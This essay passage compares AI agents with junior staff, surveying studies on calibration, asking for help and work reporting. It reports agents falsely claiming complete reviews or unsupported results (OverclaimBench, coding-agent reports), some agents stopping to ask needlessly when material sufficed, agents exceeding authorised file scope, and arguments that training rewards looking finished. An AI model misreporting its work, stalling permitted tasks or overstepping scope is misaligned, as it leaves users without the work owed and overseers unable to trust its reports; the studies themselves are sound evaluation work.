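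*Blind Spots* (2026) had agents estimate their chance of success before they began two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. The models gave lower estimates on the harder set, but their success rates fell by more.

### Are people any better?

People are often overconfident too. Don Moore and Paul Healy's *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. An accountant who expects to get nine reconciliations right but gets only seven has overestimated her performance. If she wrongly thinks she is better than her colleagues, she has overestimated her rank. And if she is 99% sure, with little reason, that a bill is between £900 and £1,000, she is too certain of what she knows. The three don't always occur together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks,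 people tend to overestimate their own scores but also to think they did worse than others. The evidence on agents in this section is mostly about whether they overestimate their own performance.

In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described what is now called the *hard-easy effect*, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 language models, which were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones. Across six sets of questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time.

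A common explanation is that difficulty affects success more than it affects confidence. If someone's success rate falls from 95% on easy tasks to 25% on hard ones, but their confidence falls only from 85% to 65%, they will be 10 points underconfident on the easy tasks and 40 points overconfident on the hard ones, even if their attitude stays the same.

This makes the software repairs a poor basis for judging agents in general. The three models succeeded on only 22% to 35% of them, and people who failed that often would probably be overconfident too. If the manager's agent gets 95% of invoices right, it may underestimate its accuracy. Difficulty also had much less effect on overconfidence in models that reason before answering. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and varied how close the guess had to be. Each 10-point rise in difficulty increased overconfidence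 by about 7 points in ordinary chat models but by less than 2 points in reasoning models.

A fair comparison requires people and models to do the same tasks, and *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) gave them several. When people and chatbots predicted the results of American football games, neither group was good at telling which of its predictions would be right. Discrimination, which measures this ability, was 0.52 for people, 0.55 for ChatGPT and 0.60 for Google's Bard. For Oscar predictions, it was 0.58 for people and 0.75 for ChatGPT.

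The most informative comparison came from a drawing game in which 164 people and two chatbots tried to identify 20 quick sketches. Before starting, they estimated how many they would get right, and afterwards they estimated how many they had got right. Each chatbot played 30 times.

| | People | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number right | 12.4 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Average estimate before | 13.1 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
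| Average estimate after | 12.9 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Average size of error before | 3.0 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Average size of error after | 2.4 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Discrimination between sketches | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Before the game, the average person's estimate of how many sketches they would identify was off by three. The group's average estimate was close because some people guessed too high and others too low. ChatGPT's estimates before the game were more accurate than people's. Playing the game improved people's estimates but made ChatGPT's and Gemini's worse. Gemini identified about one sketch per game and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

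ChatGPT was about as good as people at telling which of its guesses were doubtful, so its main problem was estimating its total score. Cash and colleagues think that people draw on how a task felt, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience. Agents have some substitutes, such as error messages and failed searches. In the web searches, agents' confidence became more accurate by the end of the work, so the decline in the accuracy of chatbots' confidence in the drawing game may not apply to agents.

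The chatbots in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and the tasks took seconds or minutes. Cash and colleagues' results therefore suggest that people learn more from doing a short task than those chatbots did, but they don't show that an accountant would predict her errors better than a current agent. Barkan and colleagues didn't collect human data for their programming tasks because it would have been too expensive. They also cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated but a few are very well calibrated, so the answer could depend on the individual accountant.

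Researchers have very little evidence about how well workers predict their success on tasks that take hours or days. To get it, they would have to, for example, ask accountants for the same three estimates before, during and after closing the month's books, and compare those estimates with the errors an auditor later found.

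## Do agents ask for help and report their work accurately?

An agent that can't predict its own failures could still be safe to use if it asked about whatever was unclear and told the manager what it had left undone. Current agents do neither reliably. In one 2026 test, most models missed at least half of the gaps in their instructions. In another, agents that had skipped part of a review reported this only about one time in five.

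### Noticing that something is missing

Suppose the manager tells the agent to pay the regular suppliers early this month. The agent could perhaps work out from past payments which suppliers are regular, but only the manager knows how early she wants them paid. *Selective escalation* means asking a person when, and only when, the agent can't resolve a gap in its instructions on its own.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents judge when to ask for help in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, a study for Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models. They took 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries, and planted three to five gaps in each. Some gaps are missing facts. For example, one query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Others are ambiguities or contradictions,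 such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones. The researchers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching.

Agents can spot many of the gaps only after they start working. On the database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the databases, but only 11% when it couldn't. So telling an agent to ask all its questions at the start would not be enough.

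The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, which is another language model. If a question targets a planted gap, the colleague supplies the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues then calculate a score called Ask-F1, which combines recall (the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve) and precision (the share of its questions that target a gap).

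Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps and an agent asks six questions, three of which each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 50% (three of six questions), its recall is 75% (three of four gaps), and its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 60%. The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

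The score gives equal weight to unresolved gaps and wasted questions, which may not suit the manager. An agent that resolves half the gaps without wasting a question scores 67%, the same as one that resolves every gap but wastes half its questions, even though only the second agent can do the job correctly.

The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three runs, first when it was given all the missing information and then when it had to ask for it.

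| | Databases: information supplied | Databases: had to ask | Databases: Ask-F1 | Software: information supplied | Software: had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

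(The paper's prose gives slightly different figures, with 38% for the best model on databases and 12% on software.)

The fall from 90.7% to 39.3% makes Claude's questioning look worse than it was. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but it could pass a task only by resolving every gap in it. If a task had four gaps and Claude had an independent 61% chance of resolving each, it would resolve all four in 14% of runs. Given three runs, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time. The same calculation gives about 33% for Gemini, which passed 35% of the tasks. An ordinary request with a single gap would go wrong much less often.

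The simulated colleague is also stricter than most managers. It rejects broad questions, and if one question covers two missing pieces of information, it provides only one of them. But it is unusually helpful in that it always has the answer and replies promptly.

When it had to ask, GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks and resolved 55% of the gaps, compared with 1% and 27% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in software (from 9% to 15%) but not in databases.

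### How the asking goes wrong

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 mini usually failed because they acted on a wrong belief without treating it as uncertain, and they asked fewer than two questions per task. In one case, according to a database's documentation, a column did not exist, but GPT-5.4 wrote its query as if it did. Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad.

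Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. In the version of the test where Claude had no one to ask, this happened in 45% of the 20 runs in one category of failures. When it could ask, this happened in 8 of 20 runs (40%). The sample is small, but it shows that an agent can write that it is stuck and still not ask for help.

The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and completed more of the 30 test tasks, which it hadn't trained on. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and training on software tasks improved its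 questions about databases. This suggests that it learned more than which database terms tend to be vague. With so few test tasks, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The points also determine how readily the model learns to ask. In a task with four gaps, finding another one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point, while a wasted question costs 0.1. Asking pays whenever

p × 0.55 > (1 − p) × 0.1

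where p is the chance that the question targets a new gap. The model should therefore ask whenever that chance is above about 15%. A manager whose time is expensive, like the one who lost £5 for every question in the earlier example, might want a higher threshold.

### Stopping when the answer is there

Some newer agents have the opposite fault. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in a simulated company. The agent reads an employee's messages, calendar and files, works out which tasks the employee still has to do, and does them. A program checks the resulting emails, documents and business records. The simulation authorises every change in advance, so the agent never needs to ask for permission.

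Agents stopped to ask a question, or reported that they were blocked, in 17.9% of the tasks they had found and attempted. The rate was 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 41.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 55.1% for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, more than any other model, but ranked seventh overall because it left so many unfinished. On three tasks that required a summary of a list of risks, it asked for more material in every run. The material it had was sufficient, since Claude Opus 5.5 completed the same tasks correctly in all nine attempts.

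Other questions were more reasonable. Stopping was most common in tasks involving business records, where two requests on the same day often concerned the same customer account. Agents took the two requests for conflicting rules and asked which one applied. An employee might well ask the same question, and a manager could answer it in a sentence. AutoBuddy gives each task only one session, so asking a question ends the attempt and the agent loses most or all of the credit. The 17.9% also includes reports of being blocked, so it overstates how often agents asked unnecessary questions.

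GPT-5.4 missed about three-quarters of the gaps in HiL-Bench, but in AutoBuddy it lost at least a quarter of its missing credit by stopping to ask. The harnesses and tasks were different, but these results suggest that GPT-5.4 asks at the wrong times, and that a general instruction to ask more or less often would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which several agents share one busy person. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. Asking many small questions causes problems in the model because each one delays the answer to another agent's question.

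In a further 5.3% of attempts, AutoBuddy's agents reported that they had finished but had made no change that could earn credit. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate was 27.5%. The manager would learn of these failures only by looking at the records herself, whereas she would at least know when a question was waiting for her.

### Claiming to have read everything

An agent *overclaims* when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do, regardless of whether it meant to deceive anyone or whether its conclusions were right. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test for overclaiming.

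In each of five scenarios, the agent has to review a folder of 100 to 519 files and write a short report that includes how it scoped the review. It might check a billing program for security faults, vet 240 mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog. Every folder fits into the model's input at once. Smyth and colleagues tested eight commercial models in their makers' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except for three of the scenarios that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

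To determine which files an agent had opened, a program searched the record of each run for lines of text that occur in only one file. A file counted as opened if at least one of those lines had reached the agent. Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Of the reports from those runs, 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review, 27.5% did not mention the unopened files, and 19.6% admitted that the review was incomplete. The researchers call the first two groups, 80.4% of the reports, misleading.

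In the worst example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. A report can also be misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had opened only 136 of them. In contrast, Claude Opus 5 once stated how many proofs it had read from each folder and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

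The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned how much it had reviewed, but its account was false in 59% of its incomplete runs. This was the lowest rate of misleading reports among the 12 models, and the highest was 96%, for GPT-5.6 Luna.

### What the false claims hid

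Smyth and colleagues planted one to four serious defects in each folder, such as a payment system that stored full card numbers. The table shows how often the agents' reports omitted these defects.

| Type of run | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32% |
| It left files unopened and did not mention the gap | 42% |
| It left files unopened and falsely claimed a complete review | 58% |
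| It left files unopened and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, partly because admissions were most common for the proofs, whose defects were the hardest to find. A candid report therefore doesn't mean the review was thorough, but it is useful because the manager knows she has to keep looking.

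Agents missed defects mostly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported 83% of the defects when they had read all of those lines and 2% when they had not. But reading was not always enough. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that it had checked every line. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the proof as written.

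### How far to trust the 80%

The rule for counting a file as opened is lenient, so the true share of incomplete reviews is higher than 67.9%. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half the text. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol opened every file and reported that it had read all 240 proofs, but it had read only 57% of the lines. The test did not count this as an overclaim.

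The 80.4% figure is easier to dispute because it includes reports that made no false claim. A reviewer may have good reasons to search a folder for likely faults instead of reading every file, and might not think to list the files it skipped. The agents had to describe the scope of their reviews, so it is fair to count such omissions against them, but the 52.8% of reports that made false claims is the better figure for anyone who disagrees.

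Claude Opus 4.8 compared each incomplete report with a list of the files the agent had and had not opened, then judged whether the report made a false claim, left something out or admitted the gap. The researchers ran this judge eight times on each report, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the reports. Most disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only left something out. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could be consistently wrong, because the researchers report no comparison with human readers. The judge and the model with the lowest misleading rate, Claude Opus 5, are also both Claude models. A second judge from another company would show whether that affected the ranking.

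The main reason not to apply these rates to everyday work is that the researchers designed the scenarios to produce the behaviour. They made the folders large because smaller ones did not reliably produce it, and they developed the scenarios by testing them on Claude Opus. An agent asked to review 12 invoices will probably open all of them, but there is more reason to doubt an agent's report that it has read 500.

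### Do more agents make the report more honest?

Many agents can hand parts of a job to copies of themselves, called subagents, and combine the results. Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 87% | 97% |
| Defects reported | 50% | 70% |
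| Reviews with unopened files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among those reviews | 81% | 94% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46% | 31% |

The researchers emphasise that the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94% when agents used subagents. The last row, which follows from their counts, matters more to someone who receives the reports. With subagents, she gets a third fewer misleading reports because more of the reviews are complete. Many of the runs that would have left files unopened now opened them all, so the remaining incomplete reviews are a different group. The rise therefore doesn't show that delegation makes an agent less honest, but it does mean that when a team of agents misses something, its report will hardly ever mention it.

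### Reports from real coding sessions

OverclaimBench covers only one kind of false claim, in tasks chosen to produce it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports that agents gave to real programmers with records of the work. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. The accuracy they report for their automatic detector implies that about a fifth of the individual claims they could check were contradicted or unsupported.

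Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 false claims that agents conceded were false after a user challenged them. Most (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place. The rest gave wrong numbers or test results, credited work to the wrong file or version, or presented a guess as the established cause of a fault. A person could make many of these errors in good faith.

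Such claims are hard to spot because the agents had usually done real work, unlike with the invented bill amounts described earlier. A manager who asked whether the tests had passed would get a true answer and still be wrong about whether the job was finished. After a user challenged a claim, resolving it took a median of three more messages from the user and five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity, though some cases took far longer.

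The sessions came from programmers who chose to publish their logs, and all involved public code, so the rate could differ inside a company. One researcher labelled the claims and a second checked them.

The manager could have another agent compare the report with the record. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A version with instructions based on the common types of false claim found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

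### Why would an agent claim work it hasn't done?

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that agents try to appear successful. He suggests that some training tasks reward work that looks finished, and that the habit of producing such work carries over to ordinary use. He also says that models barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, a related problem that he thinks has partly separate causes. His account relies heavily on his own experience using the models.

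Training could have this effect in at least two ways. The first is *specification gaming*, in which the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing claim to have finished, so it gives false claims high marks. It may also mark an honest report down for admitting a gap. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for false claims by its model o3, and tried to correct them by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, 94% of the incomplete reviews by OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading.

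In the second, known as *goal misgeneralization*, the grader never makes a mistake. The training tasks are short enough that the model always does what it reports, so doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't teach the model which of the two matters, and the difference appears only on longer or more tedious jobs, where the model may report work it hasn't done.

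The agent may have lost track of which files it opened, in which case neither explanation is necessary. After searching hundreds of files, it may have no list of the ones it never opened, and "I read all the files" is a natural way to begin a review. The false claim would then be closer to a lapse than to deception. Losing track better explains the cases in which an agent missed a few dozen files than the one in which it opened only one of 240 proofs.

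The simplest experiment to separate these explanations would be to give the agent an accurate list of its unopened files just before it writes the report. If the false claims disappeared, the likely cause would be that the agent had lost track of which files it had opened. The manager might not need to know the cause, because a harness could automatically attach that list to every report.

A developer could distinguish the two training explanations by examining models at several stages of training. If the grader is rewarding false claims, they should already appear in the training tasks and become more common as training continues. If the model has learned the wrong goal from tasks that were too easy, its claims should be true throughout training and become false only on longer jobs. Yang and colleagues propose testing the grader directly by giving it an overstated report, an accurate one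 and an excessively cautious one about the same work, and seeing which gets the highest mark. The cautious report is needed because a grader that only punishes false claims would teach agents to say as little as possible. A developer could then train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and the other with a grader that also checks the record.

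### Are people more candid?

None of these four studies measured people on the same tasks. Trinh and colleagues describe an experienced engineer who asks before choosing one reading of a vague request, but they did not test whether engineers do this. So the manager can't assume her staff would have asked about every gap or listed every file they skipped.

Workplace research gives reasons to doubt that people reliably ask for help or raise concerns. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Most had at some point kept a concern from their manager, and the reason they gave most often was fear of being seen negatively. In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (2015), Alison Wood Brooks, Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer found that people hesitate to ask for advice because they expect to look incompetent.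 In their experiments, asking for advice on a difficult task made people look more competent.

People also underestimate how likely others are to agree to a direct request for help, by as much as half in Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake's *If You Need Help, Just Ask* (2008). Many of those requests asked strangers for small favours, so the figure may not apply to colleagues.

Whether staff report errors depends partly on their manager. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) studied drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals and found more recorded errors in the better-led units. Edmondson concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to discuss mistakes, so fewer mistakes stayed hidden. A low number of reported errors can therefore be a sign that staff aren't reporting their mistakes.

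Auditing has a close equivalent of overclaiming called *premature sign-off*, which means marking an audit step as complete without having done the work. In *Auditor Time Budget Pressure* (1996), David Otley and Bernard Pierce surveyed senior staff at large audit firms in Ireland and found that such shortcuts were common when time budgets were tight. Like the agents, these auditors had a long and tedious set of records to go through and a form to complete at the end. But they were admitting to shortcuts taken at some time in their careers, so their answers can't be converted into a rate per review to compare with the agents' 52.8%.

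For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give trained reviewers the five OverclaimBench folders and a realistic deadline, ask for the same short reports, and log which files the reviewers opened. With unlimited time, reviewers would probably look more thorough than they are at work, and with too little, they would have the same reasons as the auditors to sign off early.

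## Where does the comparison with junior staff hold?

The comparison with junior staff is useful in an agent's first week, when the agent needs the job explained, is likely to start too soon, and produces work that needs checking. It is less useful in later months, because an agent may not learn from corrections and come to need less supervision the way a junior would.

### Who makes the comparison

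Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the phrase "jagged frontier", compares AI to an intern. According to the Fortune article *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), he advises giving the AI a defined role, enough context and clear assignments, and continuing to evaluate where it is reliable.

Ferrazzi and Smith say people think of agents in five roles. A tool does a narrow task on command. An intern works under close supervision and gradually takes on wider duties. A service provider agrees to deliver a result and chooses how. A teammate takes part in ongoing work, and an expert gives advice. The same system might be an expert when it analyses a large dataset and an intern in an unfamiliar situation.

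OpenAI uses the comparison to mark technical progress. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

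OpenAI also reported that, on tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60 out of 100 such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30 without intervention. A human intern would probably need help with half a day's work too, so the figure doesn't show that the label is wrong. But OpenAI gives no rate for human interns. It also used an agent to classify the sessions and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

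### The case for treating an agent as an intern

Defenders of the comparison recommend that managers brief an agent clearly, check its work closely, and extend trust gradually. They can recommend this without believing that agents are like people. The agent needs a briefing because it doesn't know the organisation. Close checking shows the manager what the agent gets wrong while the jobs are still small. Extending trust gradually limits the damage from early errors and keeps the manager from giving up on the agent after one bad result.

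The other comparisons can encourage worse habits. Someone who sees the agent as an expert may not question it, and someone who sees it as a teammate may assume it shares the team's background knowledge. Most managers already know how to supervise a beginner, but Ferrazzi and Smith say that a manager who treats the agent as one may waste time checking work it already does reliably.

Trusting an agent gradually can make sense even if the agent never improves. A manager trusts a junior more over time partly because the junior gets better and partly because she learns what the junior can do. She can learn what an agent can do in the same way.

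### Briefing, rushing and review

In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experienced software engineers at a large technology company about what they expected of junior developers and of agents. Most of the engineers had mentored juniors and used agents every day. The researchers also analysed 91 files of standing instructions that developers at the company had written for a coding agent.

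Many of the instructions are like those given to a new employee, such as which style guide to follow, where to put tests, and which existing functions to reuse. METR found that agents did about as well on its software as outside contractors and worse than the staff who maintained it, which is also consistent with comparing agents to capable newcomers.

But juniors can learn what nobody has written down. One engineer said people had to learn a team's norms over time or from senior colleagues. An agent has only what someone tells it and what it can find in the files. If a supplier sends every invoice twice and the whole office knows to ignore the second copy, the manager has to put that in the agent's briefing.

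Agents also need more instructions about what not to do. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising agents and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. Some developers listed the files an agent must not touch and the changes it must not start. Others had the agent ask them about missing details before it began.

In the opinion of the 15 engineers in Dong and colleagues' study, juniors and the agents of 2025 both rush. They thought juniors solve the problem exactly as the ticket describes it, miss the wider purpose, and often stop at their first draft, while agents carry out a prompt without considering the consequences. The engineers expected juniors to grow out of this but regarded it as a technical limitation in agents.

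Something like rushing was still common a year later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. When asked why they stepped in during an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach.

Review by someone more experienced works well for agents, as it does for junior staff. In the survey, 63% of developers compared agents' code with the requirements and 56% inspected the individual changes. One developer in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan never captures everything he wants, and that he only sees where the agent has guessed when he reviews the result.

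### Skills and limits

A manager normally moves a junior from simple work to harder work. Agents' abilities are uneven, so an agent that succeeds at harder work may still fail at simple work. The manager should therefore widen an agent's duties one kind of task at a time. The engineers Dong and colleagues interviewed gave agents tedious jobs, such as writing tests, without a learning period, but complained that agents forgot earlier conversations.

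Juniors do not always recognise their limits. One of the engineers described juniors who work "in a hole for three days" before they tell anyone they are stuck. His colleagues expected juniors to overcome this reluctance with experience.

Agents are often overconfident on hard tasks. In HiL-Bench they missed gaps in their instructions, and in OverclaimBench they claimed to have finished reviews when they hadn't. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often met agents that claimed to have completed work when parts were missing or broken, though the survey figure is a share of developers, not of agents' reports. Because agents make these errors, a manager can't rely on an agent's own account of its work when deciding how closely to supervise it.

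### Does an agent learn on the job?

Dong and colleagues found that engineers' expectations of juniors and agents differed mainly on growth. The engineers expected juniors to ask questions, watch how the team worked and remember what reviewers told them, but expected an agent to stay the same unless someone improved its instructions. In *From Junior to Senior*, a study of ten junior and ten senior engineers, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) report that the seniors attributed growth to trial and error and to building a mental picture of how a system works.

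Jiang and Colditz tested whether agents improve with practice by following 106 agents, built on nine models, through the same 20 data-analysis tasks. Each agent had a notebook that carried its notes from one task to the next. Wrong or missing answers fell only from 31% in the first ten tasks to 29% in the last ten. Over the same period, the share of tasks in which agents checked the data before deciding how to analyse it fell from 83% to 68%. A typical check was whether body mass index figures were in valid units.

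A drop of two percentage points could easily be due to chance, although a statistical model that used each task's place in the sequence showed a slight improvement. Checking seems to have had only a small effect on accuracy, which may be why the error rate didn't rise when the agents checked less. Jiang and Colditz estimate that if all the agents had checked as often as the top quarter did, they would have given about 7% fewer wrong answers (95% interval 0% to 14%), assuming the checking itself made the difference.

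The study has two weaknesses as a test of learning. All the agents did the tasks in the same order, so harder tasks at the end could have hidden an improvement, and easier ones could have made it look as if the agents had improved. Giving each agent its own random order would solve this. Jiang and Colditz also don't mention giving the agents feedback on their answers, and an employee who never finds out which answers were wrong may not improve either. The results suggest that practice with a notebook is not enough, but they don't show what would happen if a manager corrected the agent after each task.

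### What memory files replace

Developers have found ways to make corrections last. In the instruction files that Dong and colleagues studied, one rule requires the agent to update a "lessons learned" file after every task or error. Some of the developers on Reddit did much the same. One required the agent to record each of its mistakes in a file called MISTAKES.md.

An agent can read such a file and still not follow it. One developer explained that an agent may give written guidance less weight as its input fills up with other material. Some developers therefore turn corrections they make repeatedly into programs. A *linter* checks finished code for known faults. A *hook* runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work, such as after each edit, so it runs even if the agent overlooks the written guidance.

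| Developers' method | Equivalent in the accounts | What it can replace | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| File of past mistakes | A note that a supplier has changed banks | Memory of facts and corrections | Judgment about which notes apply to a new case |
| Linter | A program that looks for duplicate invoices | The same review comment every month | Noticing a fault that nobody has listed |
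| Hook | A payment system that blocks unapproved bank accounts | Remembering to make the check | Deciding which checks are needed |

A memory file has some advantages over a junior's memory. Every agent that reads the file gets any correction in it at once, and the file stays when people leave. An engineer in Dong and colleagues' study complained that when a colleague leaves, the team can lose that person's knowledge completely.

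But the notes change only what the agent reads, not the model itself. A junior who has paid one duplicate invoice may start to look for other ways the firm could pay twice. An agent with a note about duplicate invoices might do that too, but neither study tested it. One developer on Reddit reported that notes from earlier projects prevented the same kinds of mistake in later ones. Nobody counted the mistakes before and after, and Park and colleagues chose the threads that discussed supervision most, so the developers in them probably put more work into supervision than most do.

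Someone also has to write the notes, remove outdated ones and resolve contradictions. Explaining an error to a junior takes time too, but it helps make them a more capable employee who may eventually review other people's work, whereas maintaining an agent's notes produces better instructions.

### Staying within the job

Employers expect even a new employee to leave other people's files alone. In the developer survey, 51% of respondents said one reason they stepped in was that an agent had changed more than they asked. Fewer said they stepped in because an agent was about to modify files it should not touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%). Developers in Park and colleagues' study said an agent could also drift from the original request over a long session as it built on its own earlier assumptions.

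Jiang and Colditz looked for this behaviour in a separate group of 200 agents, each of which did 18 tasks. They told every agent which files it needed and said that the rest were not part of the task. Agents opened unnecessary files inside the task folder in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the last twelve. But the share of tasks in which they went beyond the folder stayed between 17% and 19%.

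Agents went beyond the folder if they tried something the system blocked, used private information found elsewhere, or just listed the files in another folder. Much of this may have been harmless, and only 72 of the 200 agents did it. Still, a manager who waits for the agent to do this less over time may find that it doesn't. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

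Junior staff may also exceed their instructions, for example by tidying a spreadsheet nobody asked them to touch, but none of these studies measured how often they do.

### Can the reviewer keep up?

A senior employee can usually read everything a junior produces, but agents can produce far more. In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. If checking each hour of an agent's work took ten minutes, a person whose agents ran that much would spend about four hours a day checking.

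In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents wrote. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Although 83% said agents lightened their workload overall, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely mentally demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

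Supervisors of agents also approve individual actions, such as running a command or reading a confidential file, which supervisors of juniors rarely do. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, because many actions are routine. But deleting a file or sending data to an outside service may leave no trace in the code, so even careful code review would not reveal it. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of their agents' actions.

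The survey depends on what developers remembered and were willing to admit. Wu and colleagues recruited them through social media and a paid research site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, careless or suspicious ones. The percentages may not apply to developers in general, or to accountants. An accountant who checks totals against a bank statement may find review easier than a developer who has to understand unfamiliar code.

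Some developers have other agents review work first, so the developers see only what has passed basic checks. This saves time, but agents tend to make the same errors, so a person still needs to look at some of the work that passes.

### Who answers for the errors?

A junior who pays the wrong supplier can explain what happened, and has a job and a reputation to lose. An agent has neither a job nor a reputation, so a person has to answer for its work. Ferrazzi and Smith agree that people remain accountable whichever role the agent plays.

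People can end up responsible for decisions they didn't make. Lee (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management for *From Tool to Agent*. Where an AI system made the decisions, workers had to explain them to the people affected. In the developer survey, 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like their own.

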